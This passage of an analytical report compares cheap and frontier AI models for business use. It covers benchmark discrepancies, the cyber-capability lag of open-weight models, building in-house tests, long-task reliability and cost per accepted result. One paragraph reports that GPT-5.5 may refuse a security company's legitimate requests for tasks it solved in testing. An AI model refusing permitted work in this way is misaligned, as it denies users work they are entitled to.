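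Two evaluators can give the same model different scores on the same test. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* pointed out that CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while the test's owners measured it at 85 percent. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 63 and about 69 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 percent in a joint British and American evaluation later that month. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget.

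Comparing one evaluator's score for a cheap model with another's score for a frontier model can therefore create or hide a 6-point gap. The WeirdML team checked who had run each of its 17 benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.7 doing most of the checking. Only six had scores from a single independent evaluator that used comparable settings for every model. The other 11 included widely quoted tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench.

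Token budgets are less visible than harnesses. CAISI allows an agent 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-Bench Verified task and a million for each PortBench task, counted like this:

> weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 300,000 tokens of new material and rereads its history until its total input reaches 10 million tokens has used 369,000 tokens of its budget. More than half of that comes from the total-input term, so a model that takes many small steps can run out of budget on a task it would otherwise have finished.

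Models that write more also reach the limit sooner. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with 87 million for the median model. A tight budget would hold such a model back, while a generous one lets it reach a high score with extra tokens that a buyer who looks only at the score won't notice. Similarly, GLM-5.2 has several effort settings, and a customer who chooses a low one to save money is not using the setting that scored 81 on Terminal-Bench.

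### When an average hides the missing top end

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 tasks that gives partial credit for progress through stages of increasing severity. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

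K3's score is 42 percent of the leading models' score, but it earned all its marks at the lower stages. It reached the most severe outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average, or 49 percent. With no successes in 41 tries, K3's true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

The second test, a simulated company network with 32 steps, also showed K3 behind the leading models, but by a smaller margin. K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60 percent as far as the leading models, which averaged 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

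Partial credit lets researchers measure progress on tests where most models would otherwise score zero, but it is a poor guide for a firm that gets nothing from a half-finished job. K3's 32 percent score also covers only one skill and comes from a small set of tests that AISI and CAISI call preliminary.

### How far behind cheap models are in cyber ability

Government and independent testers have measured cyber skills more often than most other skills, partly because open-weight models can't be recalled after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months in October. The table shows which closed models the testers found comparable to the open-weight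 ones.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, 32-step network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
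| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | the frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 |

AISI found longer lags on the simulated networks than on short tasks. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

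AISI also warned in July that the lag might not hold, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April. The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), which concludes that the lag has broadly held. Neither model completed the hardest network.

### Where tests may understate cheap models

Evaluators can also make the gap look too wide. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Evaluators with private tasks often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model, which may have unnoticed faults. CAISI avoided this risk by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, at the precision Z.ai uses, and checked its setup as it had with V4 Pro.

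Token limits seem to have mattered less than expected in AISI's tests. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

In the hacking comparisons, CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do, but paying customers get the models with those safeguards on. GPT-5.5 may therefore refuse a security company's legitimate requests to do tasks it solved in the test, so the practical gap between it and an open-weight model could be smaller than the gap in scores.

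Private tests can also be exposed to the developers of closed models. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it has to send its tasks over the internet to a closed model. The WeirdML team lists ARC-AGI as partly exposed in this way and notes that OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath. If closed models benefited, the eight-to-ten-month estimate of the lag is too high. Outsiders can't settle this because only the owners can inspect a held-out test.

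K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that cheap models can really catch up. It beat Opus 5.5 in Artificial Analysis' tests of business software, 73 percent to 70, and document reasoning, 31 to 26, at half the price per token. Moonshot also didn't overstate the model's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, reporting a slightly lower figure than Artificial Analysis did. AISI's result on new networks is hard to attribute to memorised answers. But Opus 5.5 led clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, 61 to 52, and on a physics test, 32 to 25.

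By December 4, K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*. It had been 3 points behind in October. Stronger closed models have come out since, but Artificial Analysis has also moved to a new version of the index, so some of the wider gap may come from different tests.

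### What a buyer can read from a public score

A large gap on a difficult test is usually real, especially if one evaluator ran both models with the same harness, but a small gap often means very little. Even with 489 tasks, CAISI's standard error on SWE-Bench Verified is about 2 points for each model, so two models 5 points apart are barely distinguishable. Equal scores above 90 percent show only that both models have reached that level.

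Public scores are most useful for making a shortlist. A firm should look for the test closest to its own work, check the date, version and effort setting, and ignore the overall rank. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that it is worth trying for business software but a risky choice for scientific computing. A firm needs to run its own test to find out whether the model is good enough for a particular job.

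### Building a test from the firm's own work

The tasks should be a random sample of the firm's recent jobs. Staff tend to pick memorable cases, which makes the test harder or stranger than the real work. Recent internal work is also unlikely to be in any model's training data, if the firm's contracts stop sellers from training on what it sends them.

The firm needs to decide what counts as a pass before it runs anything. Some work has an automatic check, such as a total that must match the ledger. For the rest, someone who understands the job should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Both models should run in the harness and at the effort setting the firm intends to use.

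The number of tasks depends mainly on how often the two models disagree, meaning that one passes a task and the other fails it. Tasks that both pass or both fail say nothing about which model is better. If both models do the same tasks, the number needed is roughly:

> tasks = 7.84 × share of tasks where the models disagree ÷ (gap to detect)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Rounded, the formula gives these numbers:

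| Gap to detect | Models disagree on 10% of tasks | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |

Giving each model different tasks would waste effort, because the firm would then need about 900 tasks per model to tell a score of 85 percent from 80. Running the same 100 tasks five times also gives less information than running 500 different tasks, because repeats average out random variation in the model's answers but not in the firm's selection of tasks.

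Suppose an insurer tests both models on 500 past claims. The frontier model handles 450 correctly and the cheap one 425. On 50 claims only the frontier model is right, and on 25 only the cheap one is. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 8.4, so the cheap model is almost certainly worse, but not by much. With 100 claims and the same proportions, the interval would run from the cheap model being 2.5 points better to it being 12.5 points worse, so the insurer could not tell whether switching would seriously reduce quality.

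Many firms can't grade 500 tasks by hand. With 100 tasks, if one model passes and the other fails on 15 percent of them, a firm can reliably detect a gap of about 11 points, which is enough to rule out a bad choice. Firms should also read the tasks that only the frontier model passed, since ten failures on routine letters matter much less than ten on large claims. They should adjust their prompts on a separate set of perhaps 50 tasks, because rewording them until the cheaper model passes the test tasks would fit the prompts to those tasks.

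## Reliability in long tasks

Long jobs are where a cheap model is most likely to fall behind a frontier one in a firm's own test, because small differences build up from step to step. An agent preparing a monthly report might open files, run queries and write formulas in 30 separate steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, no step affects another and nothing repairs a mistake, then:

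> chance of finishing a task of n steps = pⁿ

| Steps in the task | Model that gets 99% of steps right | Model that gets 97% right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 30 | 74% | 40% | 54% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 13% |

A model that gets 97 percent of steps right is 98 percent as accurate on a single step as one that gets 99 percent right, but it finishes only about half as many 30-step tasks. To finish nine out of ten of those tasks, a model would need to get 99.65 percent of its steps right.

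### When agents repair their mistakes

Agents can often fix their own errors, so real success rates fall more slowly than the formula predicts. When a program crashes, for example, the agent reads the error message and tries again. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes, the formula becomes:

> chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))ⁿ

A model that gets 97 percent of steps right and corrects two-thirds of its mistakes finishes 74 percent of 30-step tasks, the same share as a model that gets 99 percent right and corrects none. But the stronger model may also be better at correcting mistakes. If it corrects nine in ten and the weaker model corrects half, the stronger model finishes 97 percent of tasks and the weaker one finishes 64 percent.

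Steps also affect one another. An agent that misreads a file early on will build on the error, and some tasks contain a step that a model can't do. Results from the evaluator METR fit this pattern. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so an even chance of success on every task would have produced mixed results on about 97 percent of them.

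Agents can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. At certain points the agent had to check a condition, such as whether a measuring instrument was precise enough, and stop or change course if the condition failed. The models chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the right choice was to carry on, but only 19 percent of the time when it was to stop or change course. In 201 of the 272 cases where a model correctly reported a failed check, it still took the wrong route.

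Cheap models were not much worse than expensive ones at recognizing when to stop or change course. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3-Flash, the lighter version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, each made the right choice at 17 percent of the points where they should have done so. When the instructions allowed stopping, Fable 5.1 rose to 44 percent but GLM-5.3-Flash only to 19 percent, one more correct decision out of 52. Claude Opus 5 rose only to 25 percent, so a higher price did not reliably bring a better response to the instructions. Peng and colleagues counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent left it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports found that in 47 percent of them the agent had acted on invalid evidence, with an interval of 31 to 61 percent.

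### How long a task cheap models can finish

METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons are the task lengths at which METR predicts the model will succeed 50 percent and 80 percent of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper (2025), found that 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 percent ones. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than the human.

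The last open-weight model that METR added to its list before May 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives its time horizons as 58 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about nine months earlier. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

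These pairs of numbers are enough to reconstruct METR's curve for each model:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

Here k is ln 4 ÷ ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon), which is 0.81 for GPT-5 and 1.03 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the resulting estimates for these two 2025 models.

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5 succeeds | Kimi K2 Thinking succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
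| 5 minutes | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 66% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 32% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 10% | 39% |

On tasks that take a few minutes, the open-weight model was practically as good as GPT-5, but on tasks that take a day's work, it succeeded less than half as often.

Time-horizon estimates are least certain at the short end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily for longer tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A cheap model that soon masters half-hour tasks may take far longer to master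 half-day ones.

The human completion times are uncertain too. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), an error in these times as large as the usual difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed their doubling time by less than 10 percent. Such an error would affect every model on the same tasks, so the ratio between two models' horizons is probably more reliable than either horizon alone.

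The time horizons of frontier models have grown considerably since GPT-5. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6 at about 12. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

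At that pace, a model four months behind the frontier would have a horizon a little under half as long, or about 12 hours, and a model eight months behind would have one of about six hours. Both figures would be too high if cheap models lagged further on long tasks than on tests in general, as earlier measurements suggest they might. In a preliminary evaluation, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about level with frontier models from late 2024, a longer lag than the four-month average that Epoch AI now gives for open-weight models.

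Many firms have fewer long tasks than they think. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because each can be done separately. Likewise, a firm with 10,000 invoices to process has 10,000 short tasks, which a cheap model may handle well. Debugging a complicated system is a long task, because each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

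### Giving a small model 32 attempts

A firm could respond to an unreliable model by letting it try again. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tests how much retrying helps on command-line work. It compares the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 with two 9-billion-parameter models that can run on a consumer device. The small models are Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for command-line work. The paper tests the models on TBLite, which has 100 tasks of mixed difficulty, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder ones.

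Suvarna and colleagues measured models' ability to reach a correct solution, recognise one among finished attempts, and predict success before starting. Each model made 32 independent attempts at every task, each starting from a fresh copy of the environment, and the task's own automatic test graded the result.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: success in one attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
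| TBLite: at least one success in 32 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| TBLite: success when choosing among Qwen's 32 attempts | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success in one attempt | 21.6% | 31.5% | 62.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success when choosing among Qwen's 32 attempts | 35.8% | 37.2% | 44.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 41 points | 24 points | 15 points |

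The small models did much better with repeated attempts. On TBLite, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B shrank from 17.7 points with one attempt to 8.0 points with 32. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B solved 61.8 percent of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, about as many as GLM-5.2 solved in one. Tmax's extra training seems mainly to have made it more reliable on TBLite. It beat Qwen by 13 points on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts Qwen solved just as many tasks.

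Those scores depend on someone knowing which attempt succeeded. To test whether the models could tell, Suvarna and colleagues had each one score the logs of Qwen's 32 attempts at every task from 0 to 1, then took the highest-scoring attempt. On TBLite, picking at random would have succeeded 42 percent of the time, and picking perfectly 85 percent. GLM-5.2 closed 53 percent of that gap, while the small models closed 28 to 31 percent. The small models also did worse than GLM-5.2 at judging attempts by Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2.

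In one bad case, the task was to register a model in the software tool MLflow. Qwen solved it in one of 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes, so its choice was right 3 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 picked the successful attempt from the same set.

Even good selection didn't make up for a weak model. When GLM-5.2 chose the best of Qwen's 32 attempts on TBLite, the chosen attempt was right 64.6 percent of the time, less often than a single attempt by GLM-5.2 itself. The judging models were limited to reading the logs and couldn't run anything to check the final state. A firm with an automatic check can do better because it doesn't need a model to pick the winner, but whether it saves money depends on the price of the retries.

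Small models also predicted their own success inaccurately. Before each task, Suvarna and colleagues showed the model only the instructions, asked five times for its probability of success and averaged the answers. Overconfidence in the table is the average prediction minus the actual success rate. Qwen predicted an 88 percent chance of success on a task involving a web server with login tokens, then failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88 percent and succeeded 26 times.

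They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 1 means success and 0 failure. Lower is better, and a model that always answered 50 percent would get 0.25. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so a firm would have done better to assume even odds every time than to use their predictions as they stood. This limits any plan that relies on a cheap model to decide when to hand a task to a stronger one.

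GLM-5.2 is an imperfect stand-in for the best models. It scored 62.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, far below the 87.4 percent of the best systems on the public leaderboard, so small models trail the best ones by more than the study's figures suggest. Part of GLM-5.2's shortfall comes from the harness, which was optimised for small models; Z.ai reported 81.0 percent on the same benchmark. The single-attempt gap on TBLite is also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the study, with three runs per model and the same harness, GLM-5.2 scored 79.7 percent, which would put it about 25 points ahead of Tmax-9B. The findings concern models small enough to run on a laptop, and the study did not test hosted models such as Haiku 5.5 or Luna, which are also cheap.

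### Harnesses and long contexts

The small models mostly failed in the same ways as GLM-5.2, but more often. The most common failures for all three were repeating steps that had already failed to help, disobeying explicit instructions, and checking their work too superficially. Suvarna and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the failures, so the exact share of each kind depends on how GPT-5 classified them.

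The choice of harness mattered almost as much as the choice of model:

| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 43.0% | 57.7% | 75.8% | 18 points |
| vanillux2agent | 43.1% | 55.1% | 79.7% | 25 points |
| OpenHands | 25.0% | 49.5% | 72.8% | 23 points |
| terminus-2 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 84.2% | 37 points |

GLM-5.2 did best with the terminus-2 harness, while Tmax-9B did worst with it. Terminus-2 requires the model to send keystrokes to a live terminal and write its commands in a strict format, which is harder for small models to follow. A firm that puts a cheap model in a harness built for a frontier model may therefore blame the model for a problem that a simpler harness would mostly solve.

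In long tasks, the record of earlier steps can outgrow the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Some harnesses then stop. Terminus-2 instead has the model summarise the history when fewer than 8,000 tokens of space remain, which loses any detail the summary leaves out. Suvarna and colleagues looked for context loss, in which an agent forgets files it created or errors it saw, or contradicts its own earlier decisions. They added a category for small models, in which an agent that has run out of space proposes a "new" approach identical to one that already failed. This second failure occurred in no more than 2.8 percent of failed attempts in their main harness. They gave every model the same 256,000-token context in the harness comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of a long history from the effect of a hard task.

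### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The 32-attempt scores use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
>
> pass^k = p^k

If a cheap model succeeds at a task 80 percent of the time and a frontier model 95 percent of the time, each has a better than 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5). The chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 33 percent for the cheap model and 77 percent for the frontier one. Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can run the tests and keep the version that works, while pass^k is better for a job that runs unattended every night, because each failure goes straight into the firm's records.

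Models with the same average success rate can differ in pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, and pass^5, the share solved in all five. A model that always solves 80 percent of a firm's tasks and always fails the rest scores 80 percent on both. A model with an 80 percent chance on every task has the same average, but with the first model the firm can find the tasks that fail and give them to someone else. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

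Estimating pass^k takes many runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes eight of ten trials. It puts the agent's pass^8 at 2.2 percent and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is about 17 percent. The paper gets 2.2 percent because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failures. The same method would give 20 percent with nine successes and 100 percent with ten. It is right on average, but ten trials are far too few for a single estimate to be reliable.

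On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts at a task instead of at least one. A buyer who sees only the higher score will overestimate how reliable the agent is.

### Consistency from run to run

Newer models are much more accurate than older ones but not much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. Overall reliability rose only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on τ-bench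 and hardly any on GAIA.

Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because of how they measure consistency:

> consistency on a task = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

A task gets a consistency score of 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 1 if it succeeds or fails in all five. A weak model can therefore look consistent by failing the same tasks every time. The measure is designed to be independent of accuracy, so a buyer has to look at both.

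On other measures the large models generally did better. Their confidence matched their results more closely, as in the Blind Spots study, and they handled faults and changes in their surroundings better. Many models still gave different results when a customer's request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". When a firm switches models, prompts that its staff have adjusted over months may therefore not suit the new one. These patterns come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so they may not hold for every kind of work.

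Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the less people supervise it. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant because a person checks its work, but it would be unacceptable in a process where its output takes effect immediately. Frontier models may still need a reviewer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

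A firm that plans to leave a cheap model unsupervised should run some of its test tasks several times, because a single run can't show whether the model succeeds consistently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends counting a task as reliably solved only if every run succeeds, and comparing two set-ups by which tasks enter or leave that group. Five runs are enough to expose an erratic model, but a model that fails one time in 20 will still pass all five 77 percent of the time.

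## Cost per finished task

A firm pays for every attempt a model makes, including the failures, and usually pays someone to check the results. The cost of a finished task therefore depends on how many tokens the model uses, how often it succeeds and how hard its work is to check, none of which price lists show.

### Why the price per token misleads

In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Astra cost $3.26 per task, about 40 percent of Fable's $7.63. Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $1.35 and $3.90, which explains a little over half of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from input tokens.

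Input grows quickly because agents reread their history at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 4,000 tokens at each step, 500 of which it writes. It reads 5.9 million tokens over 50 steps and 21.8 million over 100, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the reading. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, the 50-step job costs about $12 without a cache, or about $1.25 plus a storage surcharge if the seller's cache holds the history throughout.

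*Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) expresses Uber's total spending as the product of users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. A price list gives only the last of these. Uber's engineers often left a session idle for more than five minutes, so the cache expired and Uber had to pay full price to rebuild the history. Uber switched to a cache that lasts an hour, although writing to it costs twice the normal input price instead of 1.25 times. Agents with more than 100 tools installed also sent 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions with every request. In the most extreme case, a database query that returned 50 rows used 1.4 million tokens when the model handled each step itself, and 900 when it wrote a script to do the job.

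Token use is also hard to predict. Watkins cites a study of eight frontier models in which coding agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat request. Use varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, so a single trial run is a poor basis for a budget. The models' estimates of their own token use were consistently too low.

Cheaper models may take more steps, which can raise the cost of a finished task. Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model that Anthropic released in June, costs more per task at its full price than the larger Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). It used about 40 percent more output tokens than its predecessor and took about three times as many turns. Mesa, a company that reviews code with AI, found in its own records that reviews by models with low token prices cost significantly more than reviews by smarter models. The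 number of steps determined the cost, and the size of the code change made little difference.

### Cost per accepted result

Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend adding up everything a firm spends on a job, including human review and rework, and dividing it by the number of results that pass a quality check. If the firm catches every failure and tries again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, this becomes:

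> cost per accepted result = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds 75 percent of the time needs 1.33 attempts on average for each accepted result, and the firm pays for the model and the check every time. Suppose a frontier attempt costs $2.00 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a cheap one costs $0.10 and succeeds 75 percent of the time:

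| Cost of checking one attempt | Frontier model, per accepted result | Cheap model, per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.22 | $0.13 |
| $1.00 | $3.33 | $1.47 |
| $9.40 | $12.67 | $12.67 |
| $20.00 | $24.44 | $26.80 |

The cheap model wins while a check costs less than $9.40 and loses above that. The break-even point comes from setting the two costs equal:

> break-even checking cost = (cheap success rate × frontier cost − frontier success rate × cheap cost) ÷ (frontier success rate − cheap success rate)

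Here the two models cost the same per finished task when checking each attempt costs (0.75 × 2.00 − 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.15, or $9.40. That pays for a little over nine minutes of checking by an employee who costs the firm a dollar a minute. Reading a short email takes less time than that, but checking a financial model takes far more. If software does the checking for almost nothing, the cheap model costs far less per finished task, and it would still cost less with a success rate of 5 percent.

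The break-even point rises steeply with the cheap model's success rate, from $3.70 at 60 percent to $32.20 at 85 percent. A firm that measures 75 percent on 100 test tasks can be confident only that the true rate is between roughly 67 and 83 percent, which puts the break-even between about $5 and $22. The break-even is lower for long jobs because the cheap model falls further behind. If the better model succeeds at 99 percent of steps and the cheap one at 97 percent, their success rates over 30 steps are 74 and 40 percent. At the same model prices, the break-even is then $2.14, or about two minutes of checking.

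### Errors that pass the check

Some wrong results get through, and the firm pays for the damage later. The cloud consultancy DoiT adds this clean-up cost to the formula. If somebody eventually finds each error and the firm then redoes the job, the full version is:

> cost per correct result = (model cost + checking cost + failure rate × miss rate × damage per error) ÷ success rate

The miss rate is the share of failures that the check doesn't catch. In the example, suppose each check costs $1.00 and misses one failure in ten. To get 100 correct results, the cheap model makes about 133 attempts, of which 33 fail and 3.3 go undetected. The frontier model makes about 111 attempts, with 1.1 undetected failures. Before counting the damage from undetected failures, the cheap model saves $187 per 100 correct results, but it leaves about 2.2 more of them. It costs more overall if each one does more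 than $84 of damage.

So a single undetected mistake can reverse the answer. If a wrong payment costs $500 to put right, the cost per correct result is $8.89 with the frontier model and $18.13 with the cheap one. With these prices and success rates, the cheap model wins only if:

> checking cost + miss rate × damage per error < $9.40

A firm that checks nothing misses every mistake, so the cheap model saves money only where a mistake costs less than $9.40. Mistakes in tagging support emails may cost less than that, but mistakes in sending invoices probably don't.

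Retrying also has limits, because a model may fail some jobs on every attempt. Suppose the cheap model fails 25 percent of jobs however often it retries, and the frontier model fails 10 percent. The firm pays $1.00 to check each attempt and has an employee do the job after three failures. On average, the cheap model then costs $1.65 per job plus 25 percent of the cost of the employee's work, and the frontier model costs $3.60 plus 10 percent of it. The frontier model is cheaper overall if the employee's work costs more than $13 per job.

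### Measured costs

In November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed the average cost and time per task on the Intelligence Index. The table shows each model at its highest-scoring setting, with list prices for comparison.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40.00 | 65 | $26.54 | 41.5 |
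| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40.00 | 62 | $4.00 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $15.00 | 61 | $6.44 | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20.00 | 59 | $10.04 | 25.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10.00 | 57 | $1.01 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10.00 | 55 | $10.02 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $7.50 | 54 | $3.16 | 16.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $5.00 | 51 | $0.96 | 14.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10.00 | 46 | $3.68 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | 36 | $0.41 | 14.7 |
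| Muse Ember | $0.50 | 36 | $0.14 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 28 | $0.15 | 11.5 |

Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same input and output prices, but a task costs ten times as much on Sonnet as on Sol, and Sol scores higher than the other two. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Muse Ember per token and 190 times as much per task. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list prices as Fable but costs only 29 times as much as Ember per task.

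The three cheapest models also have the same list prices. Willison compared them at the xhigh effort setting. Luna cost about $0.10 per task and scored 23.5, Ember cost $0.12 and scored 34, and Haiku cost $0.25 and scored 34.5. Luna was the cheapest but scored far lower, and Haiku cost about twice as much as Ember but scored only half a point higher.

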